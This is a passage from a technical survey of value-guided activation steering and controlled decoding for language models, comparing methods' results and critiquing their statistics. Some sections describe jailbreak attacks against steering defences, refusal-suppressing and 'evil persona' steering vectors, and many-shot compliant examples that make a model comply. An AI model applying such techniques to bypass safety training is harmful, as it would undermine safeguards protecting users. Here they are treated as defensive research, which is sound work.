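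The derivation shows that an edit to the pre-logit state only changes token probabilities, and does so less flexibly than reweighting tokens directly. Vicuna-7B has about 32,000 tokens, but its pre-logit state has only 4,096 numbers, so an edit cannot adjust every token independently. Tokens with similar rows in the output matrix get similar changes to their logits. A method that gives each token its own factor can reproduce any pre-logit edit and can also make changes that no such edit can. Kong and colleagues suggest that RE-Control may do better than controlled decoding, which reweights tokens, because changing activations is more flexible than changing token probabilities, but this reason does not apply to pre-logit edits.

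Using only the pre-logit state also makes V a less reliable guide. In training, each pre-logit state comes from a real context, so V learns the average reward for contexts that produce similar states. An edit changes the state but leaves the context unchanged. For example, an edit made after a rude opening might move the state toward one typical of polite answers. V would then predict the reward of a polite answer, even though the rude opening is still there and the edit affects only the next token. The predicted gain can therefore be much larger than the real one, and some of it may come from changes that have no effect on the text.

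### Controlled decoding with the same value function

Mudgal and colleagues begin with the same end-of-response reward and the same value function of the unsteered model, but use them to reweight tokens. For each token, their objective is the expected gain in value times a constant λ, minus the KL divergence from the original distribution. They prove that the best distribution is

p′(v) ∝ p(v) · exp(λ V(text + v))

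where v is a candidate for the next token. In this formula, a larger λ means stronger steering, whereas in RE-Control's objective it means a higher penalty on edits.

The rule multiplies the odds of token i over token j by exp(λ(Vᵢ − Vⱼ)), where Vᵢ and Vⱼ are the values of the text with each token added. In the soup example, the values are 6 and 2, so with λ = 0.25 the factor is exp(0.25 × 4) ≈ 2.72, the same as for the edit above.

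The two methods can produce the same distribution, but they calculate it differently. Controlled decoding adds each candidate token to the text and evaluates the result, so its factors reflect where each token is likely to lead. RE-Control moves the current state in the direction that raises V, without evaluating any candidates, and the output matrix determines which tokens become more likely. This makes RE-Control much faster, but it relies on those tokens being the ones that lead to higher rewards.

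Mudgal and colleagues also describe a version of controlled decoding that works on blocks of tokens. It samples several continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest predicted value and repeats from there. In their experiments, it matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples. Kong and colleagues did not compare RE-Control with this version.

Kong and colleagues also compared RE-Control with the token-by-token version of controlled decoding, using RE-Control's own value network to score ten candidates at each step. Both methods therefore had the same guiding model, so the test compares two ways of using it. However, they tuned RE-Control's step size and number of steps on validation prompts but left controlled decoding at its default settings.

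### Results on HH-RLHF and SHP

Kong and colleagues measured quality mainly with GPT-4. For each prompt, GPT-4 rated the model's response and the preferred response in the dataset from 1 to 10, with the two in random order. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the model's response got the higher rating. The HH-RLHF evaluation used 300 prompts. Each cell below gives the win rate, followed by the average reward in brackets:

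| Method | Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | Falcon-7B, HH-RLHF | Vicuna-7B, SHP | Llama-3-8B, SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 57.6% (5.89) | 42.3% (3.44) | 40.3% (−5.68) | 56.3% (−4.64) |
| Fixed vector | 64.3% (5.91) | 52.6% (3.45) | 49.3% (−5.65) | 57.0% (−4.49) |
| ARGS | 72.3% (5.46) | – | 55.6% (−5.65) | – |
| Controlled decoding | 74.6% (6.11) | 49.6% (4.40) | 41.0% (−5.62) | 64.0% (−4.41) |
| RE-Control | 75.6% (6.21) | 58.0% (3.51) | 58.0% (−5.38) | 71.0% (−4.39) |
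| Prompting | 66.0% (5.91) | 52.3% (4.01) | 56.6% (−4.83) | 59.6% (−4.45) |
| Controlled decoding and prompting | 74.3% (6.12) | 51.6% (3.62) | 56.3% (−4.88) | 68.0% (−4.25) |
| RE-Control and prompting | 80.3% (6.27) | 62.6% (4.08) | 63.6% (−4.63) | 77.0% (−4.14) |

ARGS reweights tokens using an ordinary reward model applied to unfinished text. The reward model and the language model must use the same tokenizer, so there are no ARGS results for Falcon or Llama. Prompting adds an instruction to be helpful and polite.

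RE-Control raised the win rate over the unsteered model by 15 to 18 percentage points in all four settings, which is too large and consistent a gain to be due to chance. Prompting alone did nearly as well for Vicuna on SHP, with a win rate of 56.6% against RE-Control's 58.0%. Combining the two gave the highest win rate in every setting.

On HH-RLHF, RE-Control beat the fixed vector by 11.3 percentage points for Vicuna and 5.4 for Falcon. With 300 prompts, the Falcon lead could be chance. Kong and colleagues report the Vicuna lead as a 17.6% gain, which is relative to the fixed vector's 64.3%. The percentage gains in the text of their June 2024 preprint do not match its results table.

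Kong and colleagues attribute RE-Control's lead over the fixed vector to feedback, because RE-Control adjusts its edits as the text develops. But the two methods also used different training data. The fixed vector came from a linear model trained to predict the reward from the hidden state at the end of the prompt, while RE-Control's value function was trained on the states throughout each response. A linear value function trained on those same states would have shown how much of the difference was due to feedback.

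RE-Control led controlled decoding by just one point for Vicuna on HH-RLHF, or three prompts out of 300. It led by 7 to 17 points in the other settings, although better tuning of controlled decoding might have narrowed the gap. For Vicuna on SHP, controlled decoding barely improved on the unsteered model, which suggests that its default settings suited that task poorly.

The Falcon results show that higher reward can come with lower quality. Controlled decoding earned a higher average reward than RE-Control, 4.40 against 3.51, but had a lower win rate, 49.6% against 58.0%. Its text was also more repetitive, with a diversity of 0.648 against 0.699. In their preprint, Kong and colleagues suggest that controlled decoding over-optimized the reward, and its lower diversity fits that explanation.

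Average reward and win rate disagree elsewhere too. On HH-RLHF, ARGS lowered Vicuna's average reward but raised its win rate by almost 15 points. RE-Control raised the average reward by only 0.32 in the same setting. Under the standard preference formula, a response with that advantage would beat an unsteered one in 58% of comparisons (σ(0.32) = 0.58). The value function learned only from the reward, so RE-Control's 18-point gain in GPT-4's judgments is larger than one might expect.

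Longer answers may be part of the reason. GPT-4 was instructed to consider the level of detail, and in three of the seven printed examples, the steered answer is several times as long as the unsteered one. Asked how to stage a car accident for the insurance money, unsteered Vicuna wrote only "It is not", while steered Vicuna explained that this would be fraud. An edit also changes the odds of the token that ends the response, so RE-Control can easily affect length. Kong and colleagues do not report average lengths, which would help to separate better answers from longer ones.

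### Comparison with fine-tuning

The usual way to raise a model's reward is to retrain it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write responses, scores them with a reward model and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a reward model. Kong and colleagues applied both to Vicuna-7B with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to them.

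On HH-RLHF, the average reward was 5.89 for the unsteered model, 6.05 with DPO, 6.09 with PPO and 6.21 with RE-Control. The June 2024 preprint also claims that RE-Control has a higher GPT-4 win rate than DPO and PPO. The final version calls RE-Control a "competitive alternative" to fine-tuning with LoRA.

The more cautious wording is justified, because DPO may have been undertrained. It made about one pass through the data with a learning rate of one millionth, which is low for LoRA. *Pref-CTRL* repeated the comparison in 2026 using RE-Control's official code and its own DPO training, and DPO did better. Three language models judged the responses against the preferred ones in the dataset:

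| Model and dataset | Method | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GPT-5.1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | DPO | 85.1% | 89.0% | 81.2% | −5.59 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | RE-Control | 81.9% | 85.4% | 73.3% | −5.41 |
| Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF | DPO | 86.8% | 78.7% | 75.8% | −4.30 |
| Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF | RE-Control | 85.5% | 84.0% | 73.1% | −4.32 |
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | DPO | 71.8% | 70.7% | 56.3% | −2.34 |
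| Vicuna-7B, SHP | RE-Control | 66.8% | 66.7% | 53.5% | −2.65 |
| Hermes-3-8B, SHP | DPO | 83.5% | 79.1% | 65.8% | −2.15 |
| Hermes-3-8B, SHP | RE-Control | 79.8% | 74.8% | 60.9% | −2.30 |

DPO had the higher win rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The margin was usually between one and five points, but it was almost eight for Vicuna on HH-RLHF with GPT-5.1 as the judge. RE-Control's reward was slightly higher in that setting, so the reward scores again conflicted with the judges' win rates. RE-Control is still useful when retraining is impractical, but these results don't support the claim that it produces better text than fine-tuning.

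### Harmful questions from another dataset

To test whether the value function works on prompts unlike those in its training data, Kong and colleagues applied the one they had trained on HH-RLHF to HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions. They added the helpfulness instruction to the prompt for every steering method. HarmfulQA has no reference answers, so GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of the unsteered model. RE-Control had the highest win rate with both Vicuna and Falcon.

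The paper does not report rewards for this test, on the grounds that the reward model would be inaccurate on unfamiliar data. The value function learned from the reward model's scores, so it might be inaccurate there too, which makes its success encouraging. However, HH-RLHF already contains many harmful requests, including questions about hiding a gun and finding illegal drugs, so HarmfulQA is a fairly easy test of whether the method works on new kinds of prompts.

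### Average rewards in later tests

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space*, which introduced AISP, also retested RE-Control on three language models, two datasets and two reward models. It reports that RE-Control earned less reward than best-of-N in all twelve combinations. For Vicuna on SHP, with UltraRM as the reward model, RE-Control averaged −5.67 and best-of-N averaged −1.78.

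Best-of-N had a large advantage in this test because it chose among 1,024 responses to each prompt by their reward, and the test then measured both methods by the same kind of score. The gap disappeared when language models judged the responses instead. In *Pref-CTRL*, with Hermes-3 on HH-RLHF, GPT-5.1 gave best-of-N a win rate of 72.1% and RE-Control 73.1%, and the other two judges also rated RE-Control higher.

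The AISP study does not report rewards for single unsteered responses, so it can't show whether RE-Control improved on them. Comparing its rewards with those in other papers doesn't help, because the prompts and settings differed. For what should be the same combination of Vicuna-7B, SHP and UltraRM, RE-Control's average reward was −5.38 in Kong and colleagues' study, −5.67 in the AISP study and −2.65 in *Pref-CTRL*. That spread of three points is ten times the improvement of 0.30 that Kong and colleagues found over the unsteered model.

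## Later value functions: preferences, target levels and safety limits

RE-Control trains its value function to predict the reward of the model's own responses, then always edits the hidden state to raise that prediction. Later methods change how the value function is trained or used. Pref-CTRL adds human preferences to the training. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) steers toward a chosen score instead of the highest one. *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) edits the hidden state only when its value function predicts unsafe text.

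### Learning from pairs of responses

RE-Control's training uses only the prompts from SHP and HH-RLHF, not the pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Pref-CTRL* also runs both responses through the frozen language model, takes the hidden state at the end of each, and adds two terms to RE-Control's squared-error loss. The first is a margin loss:

L_margin = −log σ(V(s⁺) − V(s⁻))

Here s⁺ is the final state of the preferred response and s⁻ is that of the rejected one. If both states have the same value, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.31 when the value of s⁺ is higher by 1, and to 0.05 when it is higher by 3.

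The second term is a regularizer:

L_reg = (V(s_N) − V(s⁺))²

where s_N is the final state of the response that the language model wrote itself. The total loss is the plain sum of the three terms.

The margin loss, like the standard preference formula, depends only on the difference between two values. It also never reaches zero, so training can keep widening that difference. The regularizer limits this by tying the preferred response's value to the value of the model's own response, which is already tied to the reward.

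The regularizer makes V somewhat less accurate as an estimate of the reward. Suppose the model's response earned a reward of 1 and the preferred response has a value of 3. The squared-error term is lowest at V(s_N) = 1 and the regularizer at V(s_N) = 3, so their sum is lowest at 2 instead of 1. This error may do little harm, since only the slope of V affects the edits.

Both new terms apply only to final states, but steering happens at every token. Preferences can affect the values of earlier states only indirectly, through the chain of training targets and the network's shared weights.

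### Small gains that depend on the judge

*Pref-CTRL* tested the method on 1,000 prompts from each dataset, with three language models as judges. Each cell gives the result for RE-Control, then for Pref-CTRL with both new terms:

| Model and dataset | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GPT-5.1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, SHP | 66.8% → 73.5% | 66.7% → 70.0% | 53.5% → 53.7% | −2.65 → −2.45 |
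| Hermes-3-8B, SHP | 79.8% → 80.4% | 74.8% → 76.4% | 60.9% → 61.4% | −2.30 → −2.17 |
| Vicuna-7B, HH-RLHF | 81.9% → 82.9% | 85.4% → 85.6% | 73.3% → 74.6% | −5.41 → −5.29 |
| Hermes-3-8B, HH-RLHF | 85.5% → 85.7% | 84.0% → 84.3% | 73.1% → 73.6% | −4.32 → −4.27 |

Every figure improved, but the median gain in win rate was about half a percentage point. The largest gain was 6.7 points, for Vicuna on SHP with Llama as the judge. With GPT-5.1 judging the same responses, the gain was 0.2 points, or two prompts out of 1,000.

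*Pref-CTRL* marks 11 of the 12 gains in win rate as statistically significant, including those of 0.2 points. Gains that small can't be significant if the test used wins and losses. The test is a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, with repeats allowed. Even if the two methods differed on only two prompts, about 13% of the draws would include neither prompt and show no gain, well above the 5% limit.

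Some of the improvement may also come from stronger steering. Pref-CTRL and RE-Control used the same step size and 100 steps per token. If the margin loss makes V steeper, those settings produce larger edits with Pref-CTRL. Tuning each method separately would have ruled this out.

The margin loss was unreliable without the regularizer. For Vicuna on HH-RLHF, it raised the average reward slightly but lowered the win rate with all three judges, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. *Pref-CTRL* attributes the drop to over-optimization. On SHP, the margin loss alone gave Vicuna most of its gain with the Llama judge, for a win rate of 72.2%, but the win rate with GPT-5.1 fell to 50.2%. The regularizer alone, which the paper reports only for this setting, lowered the reward to −2.88 and reduced the win rate with two of the judges.

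DPO had a higher win rate than Pref-CTRL in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 0.7 to 6.6 points, although the paper concludes that Pref-CTRL matches DPO. DPO beat RE-Control in 11 of the 12, so learning from preferences closed little of the gap between RE-Control and DPO.

A further test on HH-RLHF, with Hermes-3, included best-of-N and CAST. CAST adds a fixed steering vector, but only when the hidden state meets a condition:

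| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 85.3% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| CAST | 86.0% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7% | 84.3% | 73.6% |

Pref-CTRL scored higher than best-of-N with all three judges, but CAST scored slightly higher than Pref-CTRL with two of them. A fixed vector with a good rule for when to apply it may therefore work about as well as 100 gradient steps at every token.

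The researchers also applied the trained value functions to new datasets, without GPT-5.1 as a judge. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of questions about harmful topics, Pref-CTRL led RE-Control by two points in all four comparisons. On Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers, it led by 1.7 and 2.0 points. The Nectar win rates, such as 30.67%, are impossible with 1,000 prompts but fit 300, and with 300 the leads would amount to only five or six prompts. It is encouraging that Pref-CTRL led every time, but no single lead is large enough to be convincing.

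### Steering toward a chosen score

More of an attribute isn't always better. An answer can be too long, and an email to a colleague may need to be only slightly formal. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the user choose a target for each of five attributes, such as helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. Their value function has one output per attribute, and they train it on a reward model's scores, rescaled from 0–4 to 0–1.

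For one attribute with target τ, the method lowers the squared distance between the predicted score and the target:

h ← h − α ∇(V(h) − τ)²

By the chain rule, this equals

h ← h − 2α (V(h) − τ) ∇V(h)

The factor V(h) − τ sets both the sign and the size of the step. If the target is 0.5, the hidden state moves up the gradient of V when the prediction is 0.3 and down when it is 0.7. When the prediction is 0.5, the step is zero. RE-Control has no such factor, so it keeps moving the hidden state up the gradient for as many steps as the user has set.

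The steps shrink near the target, so the prediction approaches it more and more slowly. The software stops once the prediction has stayed within 0.0001 of the target for ten updates in a row. The step size therefore matters little. When Zhang and colleagues varied it a hundredfold, the success rate stayed between 6.5% and 7.0%.

With five attributes, the method adds the five squared distances and follows the gradient of the sum. The attributes can conflict. If every edit that raises complexity also raises verbosity, the sum may be lowest where neither attribute is on target.

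The training differs from RE-Control's as well. Instead of training each prediction toward the next one alone, Zhang and colleagues use TD(λ), a method from reinforcement learning that blends all the later predictions with the final score r:

G_t = (1 − λ) Σ λⁿ⁻¹ V(s_{t+n}) + λ^(T−t−1) r

The sum runs from n = 1 to T − t − 1, where T is the length of the response. Setting λ to 0 gives RE-Control's target, and setting it to 1 gives the final score at every token, as in FUDGE. Zhang and colleagues chose 0.9. Suppose the two remaining predictions are 0.4 and 0.6 and the final score is 0.8. The weights are then 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81, so the training target is 0.742, compared with 0.4 for RE-Control.

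The final score thus affects several tokens directly, but its weight falls to about 0.5% fifty tokens from the end. Training on the early part of a long answer therefore still relies mostly on other predictions.

### How often the text reaches the target

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on HelpSteer2, a set of general questions, and Code-UltraFeedback, a set of programming tasks. They applied steering only to prompts for which the unsteered response did not already match the target. A response counted as a success only if all five scores matched. The methods they compared included MAT-Steer, which learns a steering vector for each attribute.

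| Model and target scores | Prompting | RE-Control | MAT-Steer | Target steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, general (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general (3, 3, 3, 2, 2) | 2.5% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 6.8% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 6.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% | 30.7% |
| Phi-4-mini, general (4, 4, 4, 2, 2) | 5.2% | 5.7% | 5.5% | 8.3% |
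| Phi-4-mini, general (3, 3, 3, 2, 2) | 5.2% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 9.1% |
| Phi-4-mini, code (3, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 9.5% | 17.3% | 18.9% | 26.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, code (2, 2, 2, 2, 2) | 2.2% | 6.9% | 8.4% | 22.3% |

Target steering had the highest success rate in every row, but it missed at least 69% of the time. On four less common combinations of scores, it succeeded in only 1.8% to 2.8% of cases. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 5.1 times the best baseline, but that figure compares target steering's 30.7% with prompting. The best baseline in that setting was MAT-Steer at 16.7%, which makes the ratio 1.8.

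Matching five scores at once is a strict test, so the average distance from the target is also useful. For Llama-3.2-3B with the target (4, 4, 4, 2, 2), steering barely reduced the average sum of the five deviations, from 2.19 points to 2.16. It did much better for code with a target of 2 on every attribute, where the sum fell from 2.95 to 1.95.

The method stops when the predicted score is within 0.0001 of the target, so these misses show how far the prediction can be from the finished text's score. One reason is that Zhang and colleagues edit only the last hidden state, as RE-Control does, so the prediction can reach the target before the text has changed.

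RE-Control was bound to do poorly in this comparison because it raises all the scores without using the target. The new method also differs from RE-Control in both its training and its steering rule, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Testing the new steering rule with RE-Control's value function would show how much TD(λ) contributed.

In one successful case, a user asked for the meaning of a sentence about backup power in a data centre. The unsteered answer was a long bulleted explanation that scored 4, 4, 4, 3, 3. With a target of 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, the model wrote two sentences and matched all five target scores. The lower targets for helpfulness and correctness test whether steering can lower scores as well as raise them, though few users would ask for a less correct answer.

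Even imprecise control can help a user explore trade-offs, because a response that misses its target can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues looked for responses that scored well on both coherence and complexity, and kept those that no other response beat on both. They then steered toward the midpoints of the widest gaps between neighbouring responses. This produced 69 unbeaten responses, compared with 45 from a grid search and 29 from the unsteered model.

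### Working backward from unsafe text

Most responses need no safety correction, and editing them risks making them worse. Karnik and Bansal use backward reachability, a method from the control of aircraft and self-driving cars, to decide when to edit. An engineer starts with a set of failures and works backward to find every state that leads to one. If the failure is driving off a cliff, those states include some in which the car is still on the road but moving too fast to stop. Similarly, an unfinished sentence may contain nothing offensive but still be heading for an insult.

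For language models, Karnik and Bansal use a classifier trained on tweets, which estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive. They define a safety margin, ℓ = 0.5 − c, which is zero or negative when the text counts as unsafe. The value of a state is the lowest margin from that token to the end of the response:

V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_k) for k = t, …, T

Suppose the margins at four successive tokens are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1. The value at the first token is −0.2, because the text will become offensive at the third. A value function that predicts only the final margin would give 0.1 and miss the offensive text.

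In control theory, the strict definition covers states from which no action can prevent failure. Steering would be useless there, so Karnik and Bansal instead look for states that lead to failure if nobody intervenes. They also assume that the model always chooses its most likely token, so each text has only one possible continuation.

They train one version of the value function by working backward from the last token, where V equals ℓ:

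V(z_t) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z_t) + γ min(ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}))

The method uses γ = 0.99, so a low margin has less effect on the value at tokens further before it. If γ were 1, the low margin would pass back unchanged to every earlier token. If the margin stays at 0.4 and then drops to −0.2, the value falls below zero about 40 tokens before the drop. A simpler version trains the value at every token to equal the final margin. These are the "worst-moment" and "final-score" versions below.

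### The trigger and the edit

BRT-Align checks the hidden state at layer 20 for each new token. If the state's value V(z) is above a threshold α, it makes no edit. Otherwise, it tries random edits of length up to R and keeps the one that gives the highest value.

BRT-Align tries random edits and uses its guiding model only to score them, so it never computes a gradient. This is inefficient in so many dimensions. When the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, a random edit typically has only about 1/64 of its length along the gradient, so it has to be long to have much effect. For Qwen2-1.5B, Karnik and Bansal set the limit on edit length, R, to 100, although the longest hidden state they measured at that layer had a length of 80. They describe the edits as minimal, but the method selects the edit with the highest value within the limit, not the shortest one that brings the state above the threshold.

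### Detection, false alarms and steering

As a warning system for Llama-2-7B, the worst-moment version flagged 98.5% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 25.0% of safe ones. The final-score version flagged 96.0% of unsafe responses and 16.1% of safe ones. False alarms can outnumber correct warnings because most responses are safe. On BeaverTails, one of the three test sets, 14% of Llama-2's responses were unsafe. At that rate, about 61% of the worst-moment version's warnings would be false.

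The worst-moment version gave its first correct warning after 7 to 12 tokens on average, and the final-score version after 10 to 29. Karnik and Bansal report that the worst-moment version flags harmful text 7 to 10 tokens before it appears. It may warn earlier partly because it is more likely to flag any text, which also produces the extra false alarms.

RE-Control's value function flagged almost no responses, safe or unsafe. In principle, it should predict the same final score as the final-score version, so it probably failed because it learned that score poorly here, not because that score was the wrong thing to predict.

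The steering test used prompts for which the unsteered response was offensive. The middle columns show how many of those responses became inoffensive, and the last column covers all prompts:

| Model | RE-Control | Final-score version | Worst-moment version | Safe on all prompts, unsteered → worst-moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% | 92.0% → 96.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% | 90.1% → 95.9% |
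| Ministral-8B | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% | 92.5% → 96.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% | 96.1% → 97.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

BRT-Align clearly removed more offensive text than RE-Control. The worst-moment version did much better than the final-score version only on Falcon, which suggests that the benefit may come more from accurate training and the trigger than from tracking the worst moment.

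The last column is less impressive than the others. Correcting 67.4% of gpt-oss-20b's unsafe responses should have raised its overall safety rate from 98.1% to about 99.4%, but the rate reached only 98.3%. The other four models also fell short of their expected rates. Steering probably made some safe responses offensive, since false alarms cause some safe responses to be steered.

Karnik and Bansal used the same classifier to train the value function and to evaluate the results, and it detects only offensive language. On UltraSafety, a set of harmful instructions written to get around safety training, the classifier rated 97.9% of unsteered Qwen2-1.5B's responses as safe, which suggests that it rates harmful advice as safe when it is politely worded. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that other harms, such as misinformation, need other classifiers. They also chose the settings for both methods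 on the BeaverTails test set and then included that set in the evaluation.

### A trigger with a gradient

*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combines a trigger with a gradient-based edit. It trains a non-linear classifier, b(h), to be positive for safe hidden states and negative for unsafe ones. When b falls below zero, a formula gives the smallest edit along ∇b that meets a condition on how fast b must recover. The method doesn't need repeated steps or random search.

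On Ministral-8B, BarrierSteer reduced the average success rate of nine known attacks from 51.2% to 0.8%. An attack that adapted to the defence succeeded 19.6% of the time on Ministral-8B, down from 74.0%, and 53.0% of the time on Gemma-2-9B, down from 70.0%. The defence was much weaker when the researchers kept the same trigger but added a fixed vector instead, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as its timing.

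Tran and colleagues prove, under a local approximation of how hidden states change, that the edit moves the state toward the region where b is positive. The proof does not cover text that b misclassifies. The method also did not always preserve ability. Qwen2-1.5B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

### Ranking, calibration and thresholds

These methods differ in which value function errors they can tolerate. Suppose three states have true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and a value function predicts 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The predictions rank the states correctly, which is what Pref-CTRL's margin loss trains for, so an edit toward the highest prediction would still lead to the best state.

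The same predictions would cause errors in a method that aims at a particular score. With a target of 0.6, the method would accept the middle state, whose true value is 0.5. Target-level steering needs calibrated predictions, so that states predicted to score 0.6 actually average 0.6, and the same must hold for any other target a user might set.

A safety trigger only needs to place each state on the correct side of a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would miss the state whose true value is 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would fix the error without retraining. But once BRT-Align intervenes, it also relies on ranking, because it selects among edits by their predicted values. Those edits can move the hidden state far from the training data, where even the ranking may be wrong. Pref-CTRL has the same problem because its margin loss ranks only the unedited final states of written responses.

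Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, work out how a threshold controls false alarms. Their method removes candidate tokens whose value, the probability that the finished response will be safe, falls below a threshold c. It does not change hidden states. Errors in the estimated value matter only near the threshold. For example, if a token's true value is 0.9 and c is 0.5, the method still keeps the token when the estimate is off by 0.3.

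With a perfect value function, false alarms also have an upper limit. Suppose 900 of every 1,000 responses to a prompt are safe and c is 0.5. Of the responses whose value ever drops below 0.5, at least half must turn out unsafe. Since only 100 responses are unsafe in total, the value can drop below 0.5 in at most 100 safe ones, or 11% of the 900. For a prompt with safety probability p, the general limit is

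c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

Lowering c to 0.2 reduces the limit to 2.8%, but lets more unsafe responses through.

A learned value function can break this limit. Einbinder and colleagues therefore use a separate collection of safe responses to choose the threshold c, so that the value falls below c for at most a set share of those responses. This controls false alarms even when the predictions are poorly calibrated, but it does not limit the number of missed unsafe responses, which depends on how well the value function separates unsafe responses from safe ones.

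## Keeping the text fluent

A strong enough edit can score well under the guiding model and still make the language model write nonsense. The language model's layers were trained on hidden states that came from real text. An edit replaces such a state with one that no text produced, and the later layers were never trained to process it.

### Hidden states that no prompt produces

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context window, so it can receive only a finite number of prompts. At a given layer, each prompt produces one hidden state per token. The states that prompts can produce are therefore isolated points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that adding a steering vector almost surely moves the model to a state that no prompt could have produced.

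The proof uses the distance between a steered state and the ordinary state of some other prompt. This distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of falling in. Mishra and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one example of weights for which the two states differ. "Almost surely" refers to the random weights at the start of training, and earlier work had shown that training preserves the property.

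The result applies to random vectors and the usual averaged steering vectors. An adversary could choose a vector that gives exactly the state another prompt produces without steering, but the two sequences of states would almost surely diverge at the next token.

This doesn't prove that steering damages text. Even an edit too small to change a single word produces a state that matches no ordinary one, so any damage must depend on how far the edited state is from ordinary states. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work. Their proofs cover only fixed steering vectors. They also ignore rounding in low-precision models, although a test on a model with 4-bit weights gave similar results.

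The experiments tested whether a search could recover prompts from hidden states. The search runs every token in the vocabulary through the model at the first position, keeps the one whose hidden state matches, and moves on to the next position. The tests covered three models with about a billion weights or fewer and two kinds of steering vector, one that suppresses refusals and one that gives the model an "evil" persona. The search recovered the prompts from unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

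They then had the search accept the closest token at each position, even when no token matched. This usually rebuilt the original prompt, including at high steering strengths, and the model answered the rebuilt prompt as it would without steering. The steered state is still closest to the original prompt, but it lies in a region that no prompt reaches. Suppressing refusals therefore doesn't seem to work by making a harmful request look like a different one.

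The same behaviour can also come from very different hidden states. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model began to comply, as it does under steering, but its hidden states were further from the steered ones than with no examples.

The recommended strength for the persona vector is 2, which worked for the Qwen model. At that strength, the Llama and Gemma models wrote what Mishra and colleagues call "garbage", so the researchers used a strength of 1 for both. This did not ruin the text, although a strength of 1, like a strength of 2, leads to states that no prompt can produce.

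The kind of damage also depends on where the edit is made. The effects of an edit to the cache or a middle layer are hard to predict, because later blocks process the unfamiliar vectors. An edit to the pre-logit state does all of its immediate harm to the next-token distribution, where KL divergence can measure it.

### PPLM: a penalty and a mixture

Dathathri and colleagues warn that without restraint, PPLM soon produces the textual equivalent of fooling images, as the text moves into regions where the language model assigns low probability. PPLM has two safeguards against this. The first is a KL penalty in the quantity whose gradient it follows:

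log p(a|x) − 0.01 · KL(q‖p)

Here q is the edited next-token distribution and p is the unedited one. Dathathri and colleagues found that a weight of 0.01 worked well across tasks.

The penalty can be very weak. In the earlier three-token bag-of-words example, one step raises the listed token's probability from 0.333 to 0.665. Its log-probability rises by 0.69, while the KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.27. The KL divergence is multiplied by 0.01, so the penalty is only 0.0027. At the second step, the attribute's gradient has length 0.452 and the weighted KL gradient has length 0.004, so the penalty barely changes the direction of the edit. The penalty should matter more with a discriminator, whose gradient shrinks as the text grows longer.

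The penalty also has no effect on the first step of a passage, because it can pull the distribution back only after an edit has moved it. Before any edit, q and p are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

The second safeguard applies when the software draws a token. PPLM samples from a geometric mixture of the two distributions:

p′(v) ∝ q(v)^m · p(v)^(1−m)

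Setting m = 1 gives the edited distribution, and m = 0 gives the original. Dathathri and colleagues recommend values of m between 0.8 and 0.95. In the three-token example, m = 0.9 lowers the listed token's probability from 0.665 to 0.636.

The mixture adds 90% of each token's edited score to 10% of its original score. For an edit to the pre-logit state, this would be exactly the same as shortening the edit by 10%. For PPLM's edits to the cache, the two are only roughly similar, because the scores do not change in proportion to the edit.

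The mixture partly protects against words to which the original model gives almost no probability. Suppose an edit raises the probability of the implausible one of two candidates from one in a million to 50%. The mixture lowers it to 20% with m = 0.9 and to 6% with m = 0.8, which are both still far too high for a word that doesn't belong in the sentence. DExperts is stricter, since it excludes every token outside the main model's nucleus.

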